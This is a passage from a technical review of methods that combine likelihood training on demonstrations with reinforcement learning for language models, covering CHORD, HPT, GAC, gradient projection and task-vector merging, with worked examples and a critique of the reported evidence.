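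| Test | Random blocks | Every block once |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| MATH-500 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| HumanEval | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Countdown | 44.1 | 66.4 |
| Sudoku | 61.2 | 91.4 |

The average gain was 12.8 points, but most of it came from the two puzzles. On the other three tests, the average gain was 3.8 points, similar to the gains in the VRPO ablations.

*DARE* (2026) compares several RL methods on two diffusion models and finds that those based on the ELBO collapse more often, which it attributes to their dependence on the number of draws. However, d1, which approximates the likelihood differently, also became unstable on Countdown.

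Drawing more samples does not correct any gap between the ELBO and the probability with which the model actually generates a response. Zhu and colleagues consider this gap negligible for a well-trained model. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *GDSD*, because decoders usually keep the tokens the network is most confident about and work block by block, whereas the ELBO assumes random masks. The gap may affect DPO less than RL with importance ratios, because part of the error cancels when the policy and the reference model have similar gaps.

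Tang and colleagues' method, guided denoiser self-distillation, does not estimate the response's likelihood. For each masked text, it trains the network towards its own earlier log-probabilities, raised if the response had a positive advantage and lowered if it had a negative one. The loss is the squared distance from this target. The code squares the error for each masked text before averaging, so a single draw gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the loss. They report gains of up to 19.6 points over earlier ELBO-based methods on planning tasks with Dream-7B, and of 0.6 to 5 points with LLaDA.

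*AR-MAP* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids noisy likelihoods during training. Some diffusion models, including Dream-7B, started as ordinary language models and kept the same architecture. Lin and colleagues run DPO on the ordinary model, where log-probabilities are exact, then scale the resulting change in weights and add it to the diffusion model. They choose the scaling factor that makes the diffusion model rank the most training pairs correctly, and only this choice requires masked estimates. The method matched or exceeded VRPO across six tests, but it needs an ordinary model with matching weights.

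## CHORD, HPT and GAC: adapting the balance during training

InstructGPT and Iterative RPO used a fixed likelihood coefficient, although the size and noise of the two gradients change as the policy learns. Three recent methods adjust the balance during training. CHORD uses a schedule, hybrid post-training (HPT) uses how often the policy answers a question correctly, and the guided adaptive controller (GAC) uses estimates of how noisy the two gradients are. All three combine a likelihood loss on demonstrations with RL, mostly on verifiable rewards.

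### A common form for both gradients

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, introduce HPT and show that many losses have a gradient of the form

$$m\,\frac{A}{q}\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta,$$

where $A$ is an advantage, $q$ is a probability, and $m$ is 0 for tokens that clipping removes and 1 for the rest. This is again the gradient of a log-probability times a coefficient, here $mA\pi_\theta/q$. SRFT, one of the methods in the table, puts demonstrations into GRPO's groups of responses.

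| Loss | $A$ | $q$ | Coefficient of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | 1 | $\pi_\theta$ | 1 |
| REINFORCE | advantage | $\pi_\theta$ | $A$ |
| GRPO | normalised advantage | $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | $\rho A$, or 0 if clipped |
| SRFT, on demonstrations | normalised advantage | 1 | $\pi_\theta A$ |

SRFT sets $q$ to 1 because nobody knows how likely the demonstration's source was to produce it. Lv and colleagues point out that this introduces a large bias.

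The formula leaves out whether the text comes from the policy or from demonstrations. Lv and colleagues combine the two sources by giving each response the advantage

$$r+\lambda\,\frac{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution that produced the demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is $\mu$ in their notation. The identity is exact, but it would make a poor estimator. In the two-response example, the likelihood gradient on A was 0.9 with no noise when A had a probability of 0.1. Computed from the policy's samples, it would be 9 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2.7. In practice HPT therefore takes each gradient from its own text.

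Lv and colleagues also conclude that the two losses optimise one objective "without intrinsic conflict". But any two losses can be added into one objective, even when their gradients point in opposite directions, as they did in the two-response example when the demonstration was B.

### Differences in gradient size

Two losses of this form can have gradients of very different sizes. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on most questions and with DPO on 128 questions that had demonstrations. In each DPO pair, the demonstration was the chosen response and the policy's own answer was the rejected one. They report that the two gradients often differed greatly in magnitude, so the coefficient between them needed exhaustive tuning.

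Their formulas suggest how large the gap can be. DPO sums log-probabilities over a response, so with $\beta=0.01$ every token starts with a coefficient of 0.005. Their GRPO loss divides the sum over tokens by the maximum response length, 8,192, so each token in a response with an advantage of 0.5 has a coefficient of 0.00006, about 80 times smaller than in DPO. The norms of the full gradients also depend on how much the tokens' contributions cancel.

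To remove the mismatch, Yan and colleagues split the DPO gradient into a weighted likelihood gradient on the demonstration and a REINFORCE gradient with a negative reward on the policy's answer. They then replaced the REINFORCE part with a GRPO loss that uses negative advantages. This version averaged 42.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and DPO averaged 42.0%, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. Any benefit is mainly that this version is easier to tune.

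### CHORD's schedule

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, developed CHORD after observing how supervised training affects a model that already has its own way of answering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. These solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, compared with 659 for Qwen's own. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell at first, rose above its starting level, then declined slightly as the model overfitted.

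CHORD minimises

$$(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\text{SFT}},$$

with both losses averaged over tokens. In one version, $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then stays there. The ratio of likelihood weight to reward weight, $\mu/(1-\mu)$, falls from 9 to 0.053, a factor of about 170. Training the model on demonstrations first and with RL afterwards is the special case in which $\mu$ drops from 1 to 0 in one step.

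The schedule produced higher rewards during training than fixing $\mu$ at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.02. At 0.02, the demonstrations did little harm but did not significantly improve on RL alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tried setting $\mu$ from the average reward, $\bar r$, as $\mu=\max(0,\tau-\bar r)$. With $\tau=0.5$, an average reward of 0.3 gives $\mu=0.2$, and the likelihood loss disappears once the average reaches 0.5. On a tool-calling benchmark this rule scored 78.1%, against 77.6% for the fixed schedule and 77.1% for RL alone. With $\tau=0.7$ the score fell to 75.6%. The rule requires choosing a threshold $\tau$ instead of a schedule, and the threshold depends on the scale of the reward.

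### CHORD's weight for each token

The second version of CHORD keeps $\mu$ fixed at 0.1 and multiplies each token's likelihood loss by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability for that token. This weight is highest at $p=0.5$. Very improbable tokens get little weight because they could disrupt the policy, and very probable ones get little because reinforcing them makes the policy overconfident.

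The table compares this with ordinary likelihood training and with the method of Wu and colleagues described earlier, which multiplies the loss by $p$. The table shows the gradient with respect to the token's own logit, treating the weights as constants during differentiation.

| $p$ | Ordinary loss, $1-p$ | Weight $p$ | Weight $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.081 |
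| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The two weighted losses treat improbable tokens almost identically but differ on tokens the policy already favours, where CHORD's gradient nearly vanishes. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, weighting by $p$ made the policy's entropy collapse, and the ordinary loss made it rise sharply.

CHORD's weight, $p(1-p)$, never exceeds 0.25, so it also shrinks the whole likelihood term. At $\mu=0.1$, a token's likelihood weight is at most $0.25\times0.1/0.9=0.028$ times the reward weight. An unweighted loss with $\mu=0.02$ has a ratio of 0.020 and barely helped, so the benefit probably comes from selecting tokens and not just from a smaller coefficient.

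The next table shows results for both versions. The tool-calling scores come from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the rest from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AMC is a mathematics competition for American schools.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | Tool calling | Tokens per mathematics answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 | 659 |
| GRPO alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 45.8 | 77.1 | 1,423 |
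| Best supervised model, then GRPO | 58.4 | 17.1 | 51.3 | 76.1 | 4,830 |
| CHORD, falling $\mu$ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 43.3 | 77.6 | 6,081 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 | 2,444 |

With a falling $\mu$, the model's solutions became as long as the expert's, and its general knowledge score on MMLU-Pro ended below that of GRPO alone. The token weights avoided both effects. Other token weights did worse overall, although training only on the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy gave a better AIME 2024 score in a shorter comparison, 17.2% against 14.0%. In that comparison, giving more weight to improbable tokens reduced the AMC score to 34.4%, while GRPO alone reached 55.0%.

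### HPT's switch on accuracy

HPT chooses between the two losses for each question. The policy writes eight answers, and a rule checks them. If the share of correct answers is at or below a threshold, the code trains on a demonstration and ignores the eight answers. Otherwise it uses RL alone.

Lv and colleagues set the threshold to 0 for Qwen models, so training uses demonstrations only when all eight answers are wrong. The GRPO gradient is zero in that case, so switching to demonstrations discards no GRPO signal. Although the threshold is a hard cutoff, the use of demonstrations declines smoothly as the policy improves. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, all eight answers are wrong with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 92% at $p=0.01$, 43% at 0.1 and 0.4% at 0.5.

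With a threshold of 2/8, the setting used for Llama, the code trains on the demonstration when at most two of the eight answers are correct, rather than only when none are. At $p=0.1$ this happens 96% of the time. The switch biases the reward term because it discards the groups in which a rare success would have produced a large reward gradient. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.9% with a threshold of 0, 38.7% with 1/8 and 39.0% with 2/8.

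| Model | GRPO alone | Supervised training alone | LUFFY | HPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.1 | 44.5 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.0 | 36.9 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.6 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 18.2 |

LUFFY mixes demonstrations into GRPO's groups in a fixed proportion. For the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised training followed by GRPO averaged 46.5% over the same six benchmarks. On MATH-500, the HPT model solved 58 problems that the GRPO model missed and missed 15 that the GRPO model solved.

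The switch's weights of 0 and 1 do not balance the two losses across questions. Lv and colleagues write the reward loss as a sum over the tokens of each answer and the likelihood loss as an average over the tokens of the demonstration. A token in a 4,000-token demonstration then has a coefficient of 1/4,000, while a token in one of eight answers with an advantage of 1 has a coefficient of 1/8, which is 500 times larger. If the code also divides the reward loss by the limit of 8,192 tokens, as the loss used by Yan and colleagues does, the demonstration token's coefficient is instead about 16 times larger than the answer token's.

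### A comparison with few demonstrations

Yan and colleagues tested CHORD and HPT themselves on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, giving both methods only the 128 demonstrations. CHORD with token weights averaged 37.6% accuracy on the six benchmarks, and HPT averaged 38.8%. GRPO alone reached 39.8%, a result they attribute to raising its learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$. Their method, FEST, reached 42.4%.

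This setting is much harsher than the one the two methods were designed for. CHORD was developed with 5,000 demonstrations in mathematics, and HPT assumes that a demonstration is available for any question the policy fails. The result therefore leaves open whether either method would fail with enough data, but it shows that comparing against a well-tuned RL baseline can remove several points of apparent benefit. In the same experiments, adding a fixed-weight likelihood loss on the full set of about 46,000 demonstrations gave 37.3%, also below GRPO alone.

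FEST also adapts its likelihood weight, using a coefficient from DPO that shrinks as the policy comes to favour the demonstration over its own answers. The shrinking weight was not enough by itself. Combining GRPO with a likelihood loss that had this weight, but without the negative advantages on the policy's answers, gave 39.9%.

### GAC's formula

Lv and colleagues suggest treating different gradient estimates as noisy measurements of one true gradient and averaging them to reduce the error. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a weight from a similar idea in *GAC*, but they allow the two gradients to differ even without noise.

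Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the exact likelihood and reward gradients, and let $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_r$ be the errors in their estimates. Developers choose a target mixture, $\alpha g_s+(1-\alpha)g_r$, where $\alpha$ is the likelihood share they actually want. Training uses the estimates with a weight $\mu$ that may differ from $\alpha$. The error of the mixed gradient is then

$$(\mu-\alpha)(g_s-g_r)+\mu\,\varepsilon_s+(1-\mu)\,\varepsilon_r.$$

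If the errors average zero and are independent, the cross terms disappear from the expected square, which leaves

$$E(\mu)=(\mu-\alpha)^2\Delta^2+\mu^2\sigma_s^2+(1-\mu)^2\sigma_r^2.$$

Here $\Delta^2=\|g_s-g_r\|^2$ measures how much the exact gradients disagree, and $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ are the variances of the estimates. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu^*=\frac{\alpha\Delta^2+\sigma_r^2}{\Delta^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2}.$$

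When the exact gradients are equal, $\Delta^2$ is zero and each estimate gets a weight inversely proportional to its variance. As $\Delta^2$ grows, $\mu^*$ approaches $\alpha$.

Suppose the target share is 0.3, the squared disagreement is 1 and the likelihood variance is 0.5. The formula gives $(0.3+2.5)/4=0.7$ when the reward variance is 2.5 and $(0.3+0.5)/2=0.4$ when it is 0.5.

Greater disagreement moves the weight back towards the target. In the noisy case, raising $\Delta^2$ from 1 to 9 lowers $\mu^*$ from 0.7 to 0.43. The practical advice in *GAC* is to give the likelihood loss more weight when the objectives conflict, but the formula here gives it less.

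### Less variance for a different objective

GAC's formula reduces noise by training on a different mixture from the one the developers chose. The table splits the expected squared error into variance and squared bias, which comes from that difference in mixture.

| Reward variance | $\mu$ | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.3 (target) | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2.5 | 0.7 (formula) | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
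| 0.5 | 0.3 (target) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 (formula) | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

In the noisy case, the formula halves the error of a single step. Collecting five times as many independent responses would reduce the reward variance from 2.5 to 0.5 and the total to 0.29 without changing the target mixture. Unlike collecting more responses, changing $\mu$ requires almost no extra computation.

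The comparison also changes when the error is measured over several steps. If the gradients change slowly, averaging over $N$ steps reduces the variance but not the bias, so the error is $1.27/N$ with the target weight and $0.16+0.47/N$ with the formula's weight. The two errors are equal at five steps, and after that the target weight is more accurate. Training runs last hundreds of steps, and Adam's momentum already averages over several of them, so minimising the error of each step separately gives too little importance to bias.

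In the two-response example, such a bias can drive the probability of the rewarded response, A, to zero even though only the noise in the reward gradient has changed. With B as the demonstration, exact training settles at a probability of $1-\mu/(1-\mu)$ for A, or at zero if this is negative. The probability is 57% with $\mu=0.3$, 33% with $\mu=0.4$ and zero with $\mu=0.7$.

### GAC's controller and results

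Calculating the exact variances and disagreement at every step would take a lot of computation, so GAC uses quantities that the training code already has. It replaces $\sigma_r^2$ with the variance of the normalised advantages across responses, and $\sigma_s^2$ with the variance of the average log-probability per token across demonstrations, after dropping the top and bottom 10%. For $\Delta^2$ it compares the coefficients that the two losses assign to tokens. At 50 checkpoints, these substitutes had correlations of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.84 with the corresponding gradient statistics.

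The controller also raises $\alpha$ when the KL divergence exceeds a target and lowers $\alpha$ when the divergence falls well below that target. It moves $\mu$ slowly towards $\mu^*$, blends the result with a preset schedule and limits the change per step to 0.01. The token weights come from CHORD. The extra calculations add less than 1% to training time.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same kind of data as CHORD, with 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 questions for RL. The AMC scores below are averages over three random seeds.

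| Method | AMC (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 52.1 |
| Fixed $\mu$ of 0.58 | 62.1 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5 |
| HPT | 63.4 |
| GAC without token weights | 65.8 |
| GAC | 67.2 |

GAC's reported leads over HPT were similar in other tests. GAC scored 2.8 points higher on the programming benchmark MBPP and 3.1 points higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On AMC, the lead was 2.2 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points with a 14-billion-parameter model.

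### Problems with the evidence for GAC

A high correlation is not enough for the formula to work, because $\mu^*$ depends on the relative sizes of the three quantities. A substitute that always equals one fifth of the true reward variance correlates perfectly with it, but in the example it would give a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.7. The substitutes also don't account for batch size. Averaging over twice as many independent responses halves the variance of the reward gradient, but leaves the spread of their advantages about the same.

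GRPO's normalisation makes the substitute for reward noise particularly doubtful. The advantages have a variance of 1 in every group whose rewards differ and 0 in the rest, so their variance over a batch is the share of questions with differing rewards. If the policy fails every question, the substitute is zero, and in the example $\mu^*$ falls to $0.3/1.5=0.2$, below the target. HPT would train entirely on demonstrations in this case, since the rewards provide nothing to learn from.

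It is also unclear how much the formula influenced the runs. With the default settings, the published algorithm computes

$$\mu_t=0.5\,\mu_{\text{schedule}}+0.5\,\big(0.99\,\mu_{t-1}+0.01\,\mu^*\big),$$

apart from the limit on each change. Setting $\mu_t=\mu_{t-1}$ shows where this settles: 99% on the schedule and 1% on the formula. If the schedule gives 0.15 and the formula 0.7, the weight ends up at about 0.155.

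Hu and colleagues also replaced the schedule with a constant of 0.1 or 0.9, and the model scored 66.8% and 66.9%. Under the published algorithm, the weights in these runs would have stayed close to 0.1 and 0.9. Yet both runs scored more than 4 points higher than CHORD or the run with a constant weight of 0.58. Either the code differs from the published algorithm, or something other than the adaptive weight produced the gain. A run without any schedule is a better test of the formula, and it scored 66.1%. When random numbers replaced the measure of disagreement, the score was 64.8%, still higher than HPT's.

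Several reported statistics do not fit together:

- Hu and colleagues say that GAC reduced large changes in $\mu$ by 73%, from 11% of steps to 3%. The comparison is with the fixed weight, which by definition never changes. They count changes above 0.02, which GAC's own limit of 0.01 per step should rule out.
- With token weights added, HPT scored 64.2% with a standard deviation of 0.5, and GAC scored 67.2% with a standard deviation of 0.4. Dividing the gap by the typical standard deviation gives an effect size of about 6.6, but the paper reports 0.72. For that figure to be right, the standard deviation would have to be about 4 points, and three seeds could not establish a 3-point gap.
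- For supervised training, GRPO, the two in sequence and CHORD, all 16 average scores in the main comparison match those in the CHORD paper to the last digit. Hu and colleagues describe these as averages over three seeds of their own runs, which would almost never reproduce 16 earlier results exactly. If the scores do come from the CHORD paper, differences in training code could account for some of GAC's lead.

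Hu and colleagues' result for a fixed weight, which beat GRPO alone by 10 points, is also surprising. Zhang and colleagues used the same model and similar data, and found no clear benefit from fixed weights over RL alone.

### Rewards from an AI judge

Hu and colleagues tested GAC only on verifiable rewards and left learned reward models to future work. They note that the formula is no longer optimal when systematic errors outweigh noise. Even random errors would be hard for GAC to detect. A judge that gives graded scores almost never gives eight responses exactly the same score, so after normalisation the variance of the advantages is close to 1 whether the judge is consistent or scores at random. Scoring the same responses repeatedly would distinguish the two cases, but GAC's controller does not do this.

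HPT's switch depends on knowing whether an answer is correct. If a judge rated the answers instead, developers would have to choose a score that counts as a success, and a judge that overrates weak answers would switch off the demonstrations too early. Random errors would have a similar effect. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers at random, at least one of eight bad answers passes 57% of the time, and the policy then trains on the judge's mistake instead of the demonstration.

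CHORD with token weights avoids these problems because it does not use the reward to set the balance. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of CHORD on RaR-Medicine, a set of medical questions with answers that no fixed rule can check. Both outperformed RL alone, and the version with token weights learned faster and reached a higher final reward. But that reward may not track the quality of the medical answers.

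## Conflicting gradients: projection and separate training

CHORD and HPT set the balance between two gradients without comparing their directions, and GAC compares only a cheap substitute for them. Other methods compute both gradients in full and check whether they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative. The angle between them is then more than 90 degrees, and a small step along one makes the other objective worse. (Within a DPO pair, the trouble came from a large positive inner product, because DPO subtracts one gradient from the other.)

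### How projection works

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". If $g_1$ and $g_2$ conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other, and then adds the results:

$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2,\qquad g_2'=g_2-\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1.$$

Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are.

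Suppose the reward gradient is $(1,0)$ and the likelihood gradient is $(-1,2)$, both pointing in the direction of improvement. Their inner product is −1. Their plain sum is $(0,2)$, which does not improve the reward because it is at right angles to the reward gradient. Projection changes the two gradients to $(0.8,0.4)$ and $(0,2)$, which sum to $(0.8,2.4)$. This update improves the reward and improves the likelihood as much as the plain sum does, but it is also a longer step.

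With only two terms, projection is a way of choosing the mixing weight. Substituting the formulas into the sum gives

$$g_1'+g_2'=\Big(1+\frac{a}{\|g_1\|^2}\Big)g_1+\Big(1+\frac{a}{\|g_2\|^2}\Big)g_2,\qquad a=-\langle g_1,g_2\rangle.$$

In the example, the update is $2g_r+1.2g_\ell$, which a $\lambda$ of 0.6 and a doubled learning rate would also produce. PCGrad therefore adapts $\lambda$ at every step, like the methods in the previous section, but it does so using the angle between the gradients and their lengths, and it increases the weight of the shorter gradient more.

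Projection also changes where training stops. With a plain sum, $\lambda$ determines the end point, but PCGrad stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, whatever their lengths. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. The convergence proof it cites covers two convex losses and guarantees only convergence to a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves both. There can be many such points. In the two-response example with B as the demonstration, the policy is Pareto-stationary at every probability of A, so PCGrad with exact gradients would never move it.

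### The cost of keeping gradients apart

Projection needs a separate gradient for each term, but InstructGPT's code added both gradients into one buffer. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak memory at one stored gradient and one projected gradient per term. For two terms, 8 billion weights and two bytes per number, that is 64 GB, compared with 16 GB for a single buffer. Splitting the gradients across eight GPUs reduces the 64 GB to 8 GB per GPU.

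Projection adds little computation: it took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run, or 0.15%. When the likelihood loss and the reward loss use different texts, they can have separate backward passes without any text being processed twice.

### Three versions for language models

Two methods for mixed reward and likelihood training favor the reward gradient when it conflicts with the likelihood gradient. GTA drops the likelihood gradient entirely, while CGL removes only the conflicting part and leaves the reward gradient unchanged. The table applies each rule to the example. Each gain is the inner product of the update with one of the original gradients, which gives the improvement in that objective per unit of learning rate for a small step.

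| Rule | Update | Gain in reward | Gain in likelihood | Equivalent $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| PCGrad | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | 4 | 0.6 |
| CGL | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| GTA | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

*GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to classify text. Each model writes a guess, then its reasoning, then a final answer. The likelihood loss applies only to the guess and the GRPO loss only to the rest, but their gradients can still conflict because both losses update the same weights. Across three models and four datasets, GTA was 0.1 to 1.3 points more accurate than supervised training and 1.7 to 18.9 points more accurate than GRPO.

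These comparisons don't test the conflict rule, because Zeng and colleagues report no run without it. In their one ablation, they trained the guess with RL instead of a likelihood loss, and accuracy on movie reviews fell from 61.6% to 57.4%. That result supports using a likelihood loss, but it isn't evidence for dropping the loss when it conflicts.

*CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate phone apps. The agent learns seven groups of apps in turn, without access to data from earlier groups. When none of its sampled attempts at a prompt earns the full reward, the code adds a likelihood loss on a demonstration, with a weight that depends on the policy's entropy. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding projection raised the average accuracy per step from 81.90% to 82.10% at a fixed likelihood weight, and from 82.23% to 82.33% with the adaptive weight. GRPO alone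 reached 81.53%. Confirming gains this small would require repeated runs.

At the fixed weight, projection also reduced the average drop in accuracy on earlier apps from 0.33 to 0.05 points. Yao and colleagues treat the GRPO gradient as the direction that protects old skills. But that gradient comes from the new apps, so a step aligned with it is not guaranteed to preserve those skills.

Cai and colleagues applied PCGrad separately to each module of the network, such as an attention block or a normalisation layer, to handle conflicts between two reward gradients. One gradient came from mathematics problems with checkable answers and the other from conversations scored by a reward model. Suppose the inner product of the two gradients is −1 in one module and +3 in the rest of the network. The total is +2, so ordinary PCGrad does nothing, while the modular version corrects the conflicting module.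 The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Model and training domains | Plain sum | Projection, whole model | Projection by module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with instruction following | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with instruction following | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

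With two domains, projection itself produced nearly all the gain, and doing it by module added very little. About two-thirds of Qwen's 4.5-point gain came from one conversation benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. With three domains, Qwen gained only 0.4 points over the plain sum, and projecting the whole gradient made Qwen worse.

Cai and colleagues also tried leaving some modules out of the projection. Performance in both mathematics and chat dropped sharply when they left out the normalisation layers, which have the fewest weights. Such small layers hardly affect the inner product of the whole gradient, so this result is an argument for the modular version.

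### Noise that looks like conflict

All these methods use noisy estimates to determine whether two gradients conflict. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a "conflict ratio" between likelihood and GRPO gradients during joint training. The ratio averaged 0.505 over 100 steps, and averages for successive ten-step windows ranged from 0.499 to 0.513. They conclude that the conflict is persistent.

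They do not define the ratio. It is probably the share of weights for which the two gradients have opposite signs, which would be about 0.5 if the gradients were unrelated. It can't be the share of steps with a negative inner product, because over ten steps that would be a multiple of 0.1.

A ratio near 0.5 does not rule out a strong conflict either. Suppose a weight's two exact gradients have opposite signs and are $s_1$ and $s_2$ times as large as the noise in their estimates. If the noise is normal and independent, the estimates have opposite signs with probability

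$$\tfrac12+2\big(\Phi(s_1)-\tfrac12\big)\big(\Phi(s_2)-\tfrac12\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise is seven times the exact gradient in both cases, roughly what Huang and colleagues' figures implied for a whole reward gradient, the probability is 0.506. If the exact gradients agreed on every weight, it would be 0.494. A measured ratio of 0.505 could therefore come from complete opposition under heavy noise or from slight opposition under little noise. Nine of the ten windows were above 0.5, which hints at some real opposition, although consecutive windows of one run are not independent evidence.

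Measuring the noise would separate these cases. One can estimate each gradient twice, from separate batches, and compute the cosine between the two estimates. Call this cosine $R_r$ for the reward gradient and $R_\ell$ for the likelihood gradient. It is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. The cosine between the exact gradients is then approximately

$$\cos(g_r,g_\ell)\approx\frac{\cos(\hat g_r,\hat g_\ell)}{\sqrt{R_rR_\ell}}.$$

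If the measured cosine is −0.02, with $R_r=0.02$ and $R_\ell=0.5$, the exact cosine is about −0.2, a moderate conflict. Without noise, the exact cosine would equal the measured −0.02, a negligible conflict. Randomly shuffling the rewards among each prompt's responses is a further control. Shuffling makes the expected reward gradient zero, so if the conflict ratio stays at 0.505, the original ratio is not evidence of conflict.

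The three rules differ in how much a falsely detected conflict changes the update. If two gradients of equal length have a cosine of −0.01, PCGrad multiplies both by 1.01, which changes almost nothing. CGL changes the balance between them by about 1%. GTA discards the whole likelihood gradient. If the sign of the inner product is random, this has the same average effect as halving $\lambda$.

Projection can also do harm when one estimate is very noisy. Suppose that, in the earlier two-response example, A has a probability of 0.1, B is the demonstration, and the reward gradient is estimated from one sample without a baseline. A sample of A gives a reward gradient of 0.9, which conflicts with the likelihood gradient of −0.1, and PCGrad removes both. A sample of B gives a reward gradient of zero, so there is no conflict and the likelihood gradient stays. The average update is $0.9\times(-0.1)=-0.09$,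 compared with −0.01 for the plain sum. PCGrad therefore moves the policy away from the rewarded response nine times as fast as the plain sum does, although with exact gradients it would not move the policy at all. Using the mean reward as the baseline fixes this example, because the reward gradient then points towards A for every sample.

### Reward gradients from different tasks

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the total weight changes from separate training runs instead of the gradients at each step. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or code, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. For RL, the weight changes from different tasks had an average cosine similarity of about 0.00001. For supervised training, the cosine similarities had magnitudes of at least 0.1, and some were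 negative.

This fits the results of training one model on the four tasks in succession. RL raised accuracy on all four tasks, while supervised training lowered it on all of them. In logic, for instance, accuracy rose from 31% to 43% with RL and fell to 9% with supervised training.

Part of their explanation is that GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group. With $s_k$ for the gradient of response $k$'s log-probability and $\bar s$ for the group's average,

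$$\sum_kA_ks_k=\sum_kA_k(s_k-\bar s).$$

Features that all responses to a prompt share, such as their format, cancel out of the reward gradient but remain in the likelihood gradient. Demonstrations for two tasks can therefore affect the same weights even when the tasks are unrelated.

A cosine near zero is ambiguous in the same way as a conflict ratio near one half. Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so a near-zero cosine alone does not show that each task uses its own part of the network. The weight changes can't be pure noise, since accuracy rose, but noise could make up much of their length and hide an overlap between the useful parts.

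Zhu and colleagues' finding need not contradict that of Cai and colleagues, who saw frequent conflicts between mathematics and chat but compared gradients within a joint run and took one of their rewards from a reward model. Zhu and colleagues compare only runs of the same kind, so their finding does not show how a reward gradient relates to a likelihood gradient.

### Adding separately trained weight changes

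If updates from different runs barely interact, developers can train separately and merge the resulting models. Zhu and colleagues do this for several RL tasks and report that the merged model matches the single-task models.

Yuan and colleagues do it for supervised training and RL. Both runs start from the same base model, and the difference between each run's final weights and the base weights is called a task vector, $\tau$. The combined model is

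$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda_S\,\tau_S+\lambda_R\,\tau_R,$$

where $S$ stands for supervised training and $R$ for RL. Before adding the vectors, their method, DoTS, keeps only the largest 30% of the entries in each and rescales the vector to its original length. It then tries 100 pairs of coefficients between 0 and 2 on 64 questions without answers. The search favours models that give the same answer each time they attempt a question, with a check that the questions' text has not become improbable to the model.

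For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the supervised vector was about 30 times as long as the RL vector. This may not reflect a difference between the objectives. In the source models that Yuan and colleagues trained themselves, the supervised learning rate was 50 times the RL one, which could account for most of such a gap. The search gave coefficients of 0.79 for the supervised vector and 1.82 for the RL vector, so the supervised change was still about 13 times as long as the RL change in the combined model.

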